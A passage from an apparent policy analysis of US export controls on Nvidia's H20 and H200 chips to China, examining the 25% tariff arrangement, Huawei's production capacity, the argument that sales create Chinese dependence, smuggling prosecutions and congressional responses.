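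The rule also caps the total computing power of H200s sent to China and Macau at 50% of the total Nvidia has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s for US use, up to one million could go to China and Macau.

The cap on sales to China is loose. By May 2026 the government had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies for up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all. The cap would allow that total if Americans had bought at least 1.5 million. The total is 15 times the 50,000 H200s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India or Switzerland over three years, outside its exceptions. The cap also applies to each model of chip separately, so AMD's sales would not use up Nvidia's allowance.

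BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A ratio serves that aim, at least for one model of chip. But the aim is much weaker than the one Jake Sullivan set in 2022, which was the largest possible US lead.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any customers in China, Russia and six other countries who will rent the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this promise would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it trained on its H200s. BIS did not discuss how it would detect a breach.

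In 2022 BIS refused to rely on a buyer's stated purpose, because of China's policy of military-civil fusion. The 2026 rule does not explain why a buyer's assurances had become more reliable.

Finally, an independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory can have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. Testing would catch a company that shipped stronger chips labelled as H200s, but it does not affect what a Chinese buyer does with a genuine H200.

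### A tariff instead of a fee

The rule does not mention the 25%. The government collects it through an import tariff introduced at the same time for chips that meet the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must be tested in the United States before they can go to China, so Nvidia has to import them, and the tariff is due when they arrive.

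A second provision limits the easier review to exports from the United States (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). If Nvidia applied to ship an identical H200 directly from Taiwan to the same Chinese customer, BIS would still presume denial.

Routing the chips through the United States for testing makes much more sense as a way to collect the tariff than as a security measure. BIS explained why the laboratory had to be independent, but not why the testing had to take place in the United States, and an American laboratory could also test chips in Taiwan. There may still be a security reason, since the chips are under American jurisdiction while the laboratory examines them and customs officers can count them on the way in and out.

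A tariff is easier to defend in court than the 15% share. The Constitution allows duties on imports, and the government acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The charge therefore has a legal basis, and the ban on licence fees is much less likely to apply to it.

However, the route through the United States weakens the government's best argument about the H20, because an H200 that leaves an American laboratory for China is plainly exported from a State. A challenger could argue that the tariff is an export tax collected a few days early, and the argument would be stronger the fewer other imports had to pay it. The use of Section 232 is also strange, because the administration was taxing the chips as a security threat when they entered the country while telling exporters that sending them on to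 China would serve national security.

The public explanations were mostly about benefits other than the payment. Trump cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that export controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". BIS wrote in the rule that its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". The bureau had a practical reason to write this, because it exempted the rule from Trump's executive order on cutting regulations.

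### What Nvidia sold in 2026

The US government granted the first H200 licences in February 2026, for small amounts, and China restricted the sales as it had with the H20. Nvidia wrote off $0.4 billion in the first half of its financial year for H200s and supplies it no longer expected to need. In the quarter to July 26, licensed H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, so they were worth less than $1 billion.

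In August Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre processors in China in the next quarter. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there from its older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

The table shows the government's estimated share of these sales and of the earlier H20 sales. The H200 estimate uses the sale price as the customs value, so the actual tariff may have been lower.

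| Sales | Revenue | Rate | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, quarter to April 2025, including blocked orders | $7.1 billion | 15% | $1.1 billion if the deal had applied |
| H20, quarter to October 2025 | About $50 million | 15% | At most $7.5 million |
| H200, quarter to July 2026 | Under $1 billion | 25% | Under $250 million |
| Hopper chips, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | About $600 million |

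The tariff may have raised more than this, because Nvidia owes it on import even if the chips never reach a customer. Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion and the tariff on them would be close to $3.8 billion. At the same price, Nvidia's reported sales would account for fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

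Nvidia has said that it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The American government was therefore taking its 25% from Nvidia's shareholders, and Chinese companies paid no more for the chips than they would have without the tariff.

### The halt in November 2026

On November 17, 2026, Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The government had not withdrawn its approval, and Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia also left the chips out of its forecast for the next quarter.

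China's restrictions only partly explain why Nvidia stopped selling the H200 there in November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, who thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. But Beijing had been restricting the H200 all year, and Nvidia had just had its best quarter of licensed sales.

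The scandal over Huang better explains the timing. He had resigned amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) noted that this had brought closer scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

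By this point, Nvidia would also lose little money by giving up these sales. The H20 made up about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter when the government banned it. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales was only about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue that Nvidia had expected for the quarter, and the tariff took up to 25% of those sales. A company under investigation could easily decide that the remaining profit was not worth the trouble.

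### Does a price prove that the danger was never serious?

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, argued in August 2025 that the government should prohibit chip sales that threatened national security rather than profit from them. He said that charging a fee would signal to China and America's allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". A stronger criticism is that officials who accept a fee cannot have believed the sales were dangerous. Trump gave this some support by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had an equivalent. If he was right, the April ban had done very little to protect national security, and Nvidia was paying to have it lifted.

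A sale can carry some risk without being dangerous enough to ban, so the government's charge for the H20 does not prove that nobody took the danger seriously. The government also charges companies royalties to drill for oil on public land, knowing that wells sometimes leak. A chip licence is worth billions of dollars to Nvidia, while the public bears any risk, so it isn't absurd for the public to get a share of the profit.

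This defence would be more convincing if the price had been based on the risk. Trump and Huang reached both percentages by haggling, and neither man mentions an estimate of the harm in his account. The bureau's lawyers, who might have asked for one, learned of the H20 agreement from the press. The H200 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20, but its rate was only two thirds higher. Unless an H200 sells for at least four times as much as an H20, the government was charging less per unit of computing power for the more dangerous chip.

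Nvidia absorbed the charge, so the charge could not have reduced the security risk the way a pollution tax reduces pollution, by making customers buy less. At most, it made the sales less attractive to Nvidia. The money also would not repair any damage if the chips helped China's armed forces. Scissors compared taking a security risk for tax revenue to cutting the defence budget.

The risk was arguably already low for the H20, which was poor at training and which the government had allowed until April 2025. That is much harder to argue for the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the level at which BIS had presumed denial since 2023. The conditions in the January rule may have lowered the risk somewhat, but the most important ones depend on promises by Chinese buyers.

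The stronger criticism also does not easily explain why Trump's advisers talked him out of selling Blackwell chips to China, since a percentage of those sales could have brought in more money than the H20. The government had promised the H20 licences before anyone announced a price, so Trump may have added the payment to a decision he had already made for other reasons.

The April ban and the August price also came from different people. Officials who thought the H20 could go into Chinese supercomputers may have sincerely objected to its sale, but Trump may never have agreed with them, which would have left him free to sell the exemption.

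Harrell was more worried that the charge would give agencies a budgetary reason to approve later licences that harmed national security. This is difficult to test with the H20 and H200 because China blocked most of the sales before the US government could come to depend on the money.

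## The argument that selling chips to China protects American security

Officials in the Trump administration also defended the H20 and H200 sales on security grounds. They argued that the United States is safer if Chinese developers depend on American chips than if they have to use Huawei's. Critics reply that China is badly short of computing power, so every chip it buys makes it stronger right away. Much of this dispute is about how many chips China can make for itself, and whether Beijing would let its companies become dependent on American chips.

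### The dependence argument

Huang gave his fullest version of the argument in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Its main premises are:

- China will have plenty of computing power whatever the United States does. It has abundant electricity, a huge chip industry and, by Huang's count, half of the world's AI researchers, and it can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.
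- Developers rarely change platforms. They program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and moving a model to another company's chips takes a lot of work.
- Chinese software spreads abroad. China publishes more open models than any other country, and if developers tune them for Huawei's chips, buyers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will have a reason to choose Huawei too.
- Without Nvidia, Huawei would have the world's second-largest computing market to itself, and could use the revenue to improve. Nvidia's sales take some of that revenue and help pay for American research.
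- The United States can sell to China and stay ahead, because American companies get Nvidia's newest chips first and in greater numbers.

Officials relied on parts of this argument. Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and David Sacks thought American chips would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts. In August 2025, Scott Bessent said the United States did not want Huawei to have a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

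The strongest version of the argument is about timing. Nvidia can keep Chinese developers most easily while Huawei has few good chips to offer. If Washington waits to allow sales until Huawei can supply the whole market, those developers will already have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips.

It is less clear how dependence would make anyone safer. Patel asked how building AI on American technology would stop China from using it for cyberattacks, and Huang replied that there was "no guarantee either way". Any protection would have to be indirect. Nvidia might stay further ahead of Huawei, or Washington might gain a supply it could threaten to cut off. But each cutoff gives Chinese companies another reason to switch suppliers, and Washington had already stopped and restarted H20 sales in 2025. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade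 research institute, as saying that the United States eases controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses" (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026).

### What China gains from each chip

Patel's main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic held back the model's public release so that companies could fix the flaws first. Patel argued that America had this time to prepare because its developers had more computing power and reached the capability before China did. Computing power also limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run, and a million copies are more dangerous than a thousand.

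The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that an advantage in computing power compounds, because more chips lead to better products, which bring in money for research. Research also needs chips. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power for research rather than for training and running its public models.

Huang answered that China had already passed the level that worried Patel, and that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. Patel replied that there was no threshold and any additional computing power would help China. Huang eventually conceded that Nvidia would be sending China computing power, but thought the benefit to American technology was worth it. They agreed that a sale helps China, but not on how much or whether the United States gets enough in return.

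### How many chips Huawei can make

Chris McGuire estimated Huawei's output for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He multiplied the performance of each company's chips, taken from its published plans, by the number of chips he expected it to make. Because Huawei's number was uncertain, he used a middle case based on the highest public estimates and a high case with twice as many chips.

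Epoch AI used a different method in a 2026 analysis. It started from the memory Huawei could get, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips the company can finish. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026:

- 750,000 with slower memory that China can make in quantity
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025
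- 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM

It then converted these into Nvidia H100 equivalents using total processing performance (TPP), which gave 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's chips (millions) | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 2025 | 0.4 | Under 3% |
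| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2025 | 0.8 | About 5% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2026 | 2.0 | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 | Under 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 2027 | 2.0 | About 1% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2027 | 4.0 | About 2% |

IFP estimated that China would make 1% to 4% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025 and 1% to 2% as much in 2026.

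McGuire and IFP both support strict controls, and McGuire helped run them under Biden, so their numbers deserve the same suspicion as Huang's. McGuire's middle case for 2025 seems to have been too low. He called 800,000 chips an aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made that many. Huang was therefore right that people underestimated Huawei. But Huawei relied heavily on foreign parts, including processors made in Taiwan and a Chinese stockpile of more than ten million HBM stacks built up before the December 2024 controls. Even with 800,000 chips, it had only about a twentieth of Nvidia's computing power.

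The choice of measure also favours Nvidia. Its newest chips get their highest TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers still rarely use for training. A Blackwell B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so measuring it at 8 bits would reduce its TPP by a third. If the same reduction applied to all of Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei's share would rise from just under 4% to just under 6%. However, Huawei's software wastes more of its chips' computing power than Nvidia's does, which these percentages don't reflect.

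Huang's main reply is that China can connect more chips to make up for weaker ones. Epoch AI considers system size the area where Huawei competes best. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But this approach requires more chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many as Nvidia in 2026. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year, well above Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

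The shortage should ease as Chinese companies learn to make HBM. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but it might be enough to supply much of the Chinese market and sell abroad.

### What American sales would add

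Bessent justified the H20 sales in July 2025 by suggesting that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. His claim was reasonable as a comparison of individual chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,032 and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, a Reuters comparison based on IFP's data. That is about five times the H20's computing power and four fifths of its bandwidth.

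Bessent's comparison left out how many chips China could make. According to McGuire, the Commerce Department said in June 2025, a month before the administration promised Nvidia its H20 licences, that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. A Chinese company that cannot buy a Huawei chip does not benefit from it, even if the chip is as good as the H20.

The table compares possible sales with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

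| Chips sold to China | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 17% |
| Nvidia's licensed sales from August to October 2026, at an assumed $25,000 each | 96,000 | 11% |
| 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 68% |
| 890,000 H200s, the estimated legal maximum | 890,000 | 101% |
| 3 million H200s | 3,000,000 | 341% |

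A million H20s is a plausible figure for a year. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth by July 2025, which would buy at least a million at any price up to $16,000. They would add only about a sixth to Huawei's output by TPP, but TPP is a poor measure of a chip designed around its memory. Using the bandwidth of each chip in Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's 2026 output comes to:

(750,000 × 1.6) + (430,000 × 3.2) + (320,000 × 4.0) = about 3.9 million terabytes per second

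A million H20s would provide 4.0 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which would double what Huawei could supply for inference that depends on memory speed. Some officials called the H20 obsolete, which is true for training but not for a large part of inference.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think-tank brief, reached the figure of 890,000 H200s by applying the 50% cap in the January 2026 rule to estimated American sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Sales at that level would add roughly as much computing power as China could get from Huawei in a year. Nvidia's output would then be about 13 times China's supply, down from 26 times. That ratio is only a rough guide to the balance between the two countries, because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and companies such as Google that design their own chips, and because Nvidia does not sell all its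 output to Americans.

IFP estimated a larger effect from unrestricted sales. Without exports or smuggling, it expected the United States to add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether developers used 4-bit arithmetic. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce this advantage to between 6.7 times and near parity. The near-parity estimate assumes very large Chinese demand and up to $15 billion in subsidies. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

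Chinese developers could build powerful AI clusters with H200s. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still mainly used chips from the H200's generation. IFP estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50% higher cost.

Supporters of the sales may be comfortable with a lead of 13 to 1, but anyone who shares Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead will object that the United States has given up half of it. The numbers don't show which aim is right, but they do contradict Huang's claim that China already has plenty of chips.

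### Whether the sales would hurt Huawei

Nvidia's sales take revenue from Huawei only if Huawei would otherwise have made those sales. As long as memory limits its production, Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes. IFP concluded that American chips would add to China's supply without replacing domestic ones, and that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips anyway by telling organisations what to buy. If competition from Nvidia lowered prices, Huawei might earn somewhat less per chip. By 2030, with far more memory available, the two companies could compete for the same orders.

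The benefit for American research was also small by 2026, when licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue even in their best quarter. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026). An earlier newspaper estimate was that an open Chinese market might bring in $50 billion a year, which is about 11% of Nvidia's annual revenue at that quarter's rate. That is a large sum, but Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year almost without sales to China, so its research was not short of funds.

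The evidence on software supports Huang's argument better. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia. Epoch AI also describes how the export controls could help Huawei's software catch up. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's, and the faults they report can help Huawei improve both its software and its next chips. Huang has warned of this process, though Epoch AI considers it to be at an early stage.

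Patel doubted that selling chips to China would keep Chinese companies from developing successful chips of their own. He pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China, yet Chinese companies still built successful electric cars and phones. Huang replied that developers, unlike drivers, cannot easily change brands. But Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, so a company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to switch can do it. Chinese companies have such a reason, because Washington may cut off their supply at any time.

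Huawei also developed rival AI chips while Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, although an open market might have slowed Huawei's growth. In 2022, the year the controls began, Huawei released the Ascend 910B, which had a third of the H100's computing power at a third of the price, according to Epoch AI.

### What China did when it could buy

Soon after Washington agreed to H20 sales in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials warned companies doing government-related work not to use Nvidia's chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, after a White House official suggested that Nvidia's chips could contain location tracking. An account linked to the state broadcaster called the chip neither advanced nor safe. Regulators later banned imports of the H20, according to IFP. By October, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from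 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a tactic to get approval for better chips. This was reasonable in December 2025, since Trump had just offered the H200. IFP likewise expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers, because China had no equivalent and had not restricted it.

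China's conduct in 2026 makes the tactical explanation less convincing. Its planning commission insisted on approving each H200 purchase. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible even though more buyers had American licences. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each that summer. Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The article notes that regulators were sending buyers to Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run the chips. Chinese technology companies still wanted the chips waiting there in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds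 import approval* (2026).

Beijing may still have been holding out for Blackwell, but by then the tactic had denied its companies access to much better chips for a year. A policy of self-reliance is a simpler explanation. Even so, opinion in China was divided. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes a camp that wanted to buy the best foreign chips to avoid falling behind, and cites a Chinese financial newspaper's view that the H100 and H200 were still better suited to training.

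The Chinese government seems to have settled on rationing Nvidia chips. Global Times quoted Chen Jing, a Chinese technology researcher, as saying that domestic chips could already handle many inference tasks but that training the next generation of leading models would be harder. He thought the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' current operations for another 6 to 12 months. In September 2026 Huawei opened its chip software to outside developers. If Beijing allows in only enough Nvidia chips for the hardest work and reserves the remaining demand for Huawei, it gets some of the benefit of American chips while depending little on them.

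A US licence cannot make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia if their own government won't let them buy its chips, which is a serious problem for the dependence argument. Beijing's caution does suggest it shares Huang's belief that relying on Nvidia would put China at a disadvantage. It also spared the United States most of the harm that McGuire and IFP had predicted, since a few deliveries of 10,000 chips amount to far fewer than three million.

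### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese AI models were close behind American ones in late 2026. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI had put the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models at six to seven months.

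Huang could cite these figures as evidence that four years of controls had failed to hold China back, and his critics could reply that H200s would have closed the gap completely. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Chinese companies also had many American chips, including H800s and H20s bought legally, chips rented abroad and smuggled chips. IFP wrote in 2025 that developers trained Chinese models overwhelmingly on American hardware. A small gap could therefore mean that the controls were leaky, not that computing power was unimportant.

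The comparison also covers only publicly available models, and American companies have stronger ones they have not released. A model's score does not show how many copies of it a country can run. China could have a model nearly as good as the best American one and still be unable to serve as many users or run as many research agents.

### Conviction and convenience

Some people dismiss Huang's argument because he earns more if Washington accepts it. In *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, Miessler (2026) accepted that the United States might want China to rely on its technology, but thought Huang would not listen to the other side because his pay depended on not hearing it. A financial motive might explain why Huang would make a bad argument, but it does not show that the argument is bad. Few people know more than Huang about how hard it is to move software between chips, and he learned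 this by building a business that profits from the difficulty. His financial interest is a good reason to check his claims against other people's evidence, which supports his claim about software much better than his claim about China's supply of chips.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Huang mostly believes what he says but tries to argue both sides of many points. For example, Huang says that Nvidia's chips are much better than China's and also that China has all the chips it needs. Huang told Patel that people use the only chips available when they can't get better ones. That explanation is consistent, but it implies that Nvidia's chips would improve what China can do, as critics argue.

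Better evidence of Huang's sincerity would come from cases where following his argument would lose Nvidia money or limit its freedom. Huang says Americans should have the first chance to buy Nvidia's best chips, but Nvidia campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made that a legal duty. This counts against him but does not prove he is insincere, since the company may have thought the law unnecessary or badly written. His statement to the Senate in December 2026 suggests some conviction, because he repeated his belief in spreading American technology when many senators were hostile and Nvidia was no longer selling licensed chips to China. In the same statement, however, he admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, the subject on which he had been advising the government.

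Officials' decisions also suggest that making China dependent and taking revenue from Huawei were not their overriding aims. Charging Nvidia 15% or 25% of its sales to China worked against those aims by making the Chinese market less attractive to the company. Officials also refused to offer Blackwell, which would have been more attractive to developers than an older chip. This refusal suggests that they wanted dependence only up to a certain level of risk. That position is defensible, but officials did not explain why the acceptable level rose from the H20 in July 2025 to the H200 in December.

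Private records would be more revealing. Nvidia must have forecast how many chips Huawei could sell, because it needed to know this to plan production. If those forecasts resembled Huang's public warnings, he was probably sincere, whereas forecasts closer to Epoch AI's would suggest that he was exaggerating. The most useful government document would be any new estimate of Huawei's output made after the Commerce Department gave its figure of 200,000 chips in June 2025 and before the July decision to let Nvidia sell the H20.

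## Enforcement against smuggling, and the response of Congress

Huang's dependence argument concerns chips that China buys with American permission. Chinese companies have also obtained many chips without permission, and the effort to stop them is a useful test of official motives. The government must pay for investigators, Nvidia may lose sales, and a seized shipment gives a president nothing to offer Beijing. Officials who care mainly about security should accept these drawbacks.

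### BIS's budget and staff

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of 23%. The money covers rules, licences and investigations for all controlled exports, not only AI chips. At the $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, $235 million would buy 9,400 H200s, slightly fewer than ByteDance and Tencent each received in the summer of 2026. The tariff on one quarter of Nvidia's licensed sales to China may have raised two and a half times as much.

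The Trump administration had asked Congress for more, about $300 million, which counts in its favour. But BIS started from a very low level. In recent years, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, four of the five countries where BIS now sees an unusually high risk of diversion.

### How many chips reach China illegally

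Smugglers mostly get AI chips past export controls by having a company in a country with looser rules buy them, usually inside finished servers, and pass them on, or by falsely describing the goods in shipping paperwork.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, they would be nearly three times the number the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country such as India buy over three years. The next month, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened controls on the H20.

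The upper end of Grunewald and Fist's range is more than ten times the lower end, so the range can be used to support very different arguments. Even the lowest figure is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement to reporters in Taiwan in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

### The main prosecutions

In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars.

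In one of the largest cases, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of the scheme. They did not charge Super Micro itself. In a Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Smaller cases in California and Florida also involved shipments through other Asian countries.

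| | Value | Number of chips at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Texas case | $160 million | 6,400 |
| Financial Times, about three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | 40,000 |
| New York case, as alleged | $2.5 billion | 100,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist, middle estimate for 2024 | Not given | 140,000 |

The chip counts in the first three rows are rough and probably too high, because a server's price includes other parts and Chinese buyers pay extra for smuggled chips. The Texas case would then amount to less than 5% of the middle estimate for a single year. The New York case is much larger, and if prosecutors prove it, one scheme may have moved a large share of all the chips that reached China illegally.

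The two departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration, but did not give the totals or the years they compared. The claim is difficult to believe if it covers Biden's whole term, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei, and eighteen times that penalty alone is $5.4 billion. It may be true of a shorter period or a narrower set of cases.

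The Justice Department announced the Texas guilty pleas on December 8, 2025, the day Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The federal prosecutor in Houston described the smuggled chips, which included H200s, as the building blocks of AI superiority and integral to modern military uses. The two announcements are compatible, because a licence comes with checks on the buyer that a smuggler avoids. But a jury might reasonably doubt that the chip is so dangerous if the president had just approved its sale to China.

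The H200 decision also made it harder to infer motives from enforcement. A smuggler who takes an H200 to China avoids both the security checks and the 25% tariff, which is about $6,250 on a $25,000 chip. Since January 2026, catching H200 smugglers has therefore protected government revenue too. Enforcement against Blackwell smuggling is a better test of motive, because the government has no licensed Chinese sales of those chips to protect.

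### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that split off from a Chinese video game company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. Buying them was legal, and renting them to Chinese companies was generally legal until the November 2026 rule on remote access. The criminal question is whether Megaspeed sent chips to China or knowingly supplied them for a prohibited use.

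The Departments of Commerce and Justice give this account of the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

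Officials seem to have worked at a reasonable speed up to that point. The joint statement credits the investigation to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, although the investigation began under Biden. Little happened in public for the next seventeen months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and that no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by November 11, 2026.

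Commerce also did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. An Entity List entry would have required every supplier, including server makers and resellers, to get a licence, whereas Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the lack of enforcement "the real scandal", as quoted in the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony* (2026).

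Commerce may have left Megaspeed off the list because of the criminal investigation, since prosecutors often ask other agencies not to act before they do. Secrecy is a weak reason to wait, though, because agents had already interviewed the company's chief executive. A request about one company also cannot explain why Commerce had not added any company to the list since October 2025, according to a CBS News report relayed by the Milwaukee Sun.

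In October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, and the United States promised to suspend its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies. New listings of Chinese companies would have put the truce at risk. No official has said that the administration stopped listing companies to protect the talks, and overwork at BIS may have contributed. But BIS had much the same resources before the truce, when it was still adding companies, so the talks are the more likely reason.

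A more serious allegation is that Commerce officials told investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, after Nvidia's lawyer telephoned him, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). YAC News is a minor outlet, and Commerce has not said who gave the order. An agency might have an innocent reason to route such contacts through one person, particularly if the Justice Department was taking over the inquiry. In their joint statement five days later, the two departments said they were correcting inaccurate reports, but they did not specify which ones or mention the call.

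### The defeat of the GAIN AI Act

Congress first tried to limit the president's freedom over chip sales through the GAIN AI Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren supported. The act would have required companies applying to sell advanced chips to China to certify that they had first offered them to American customers. The Senate included the measure in the defence bill it passed in October 2025.

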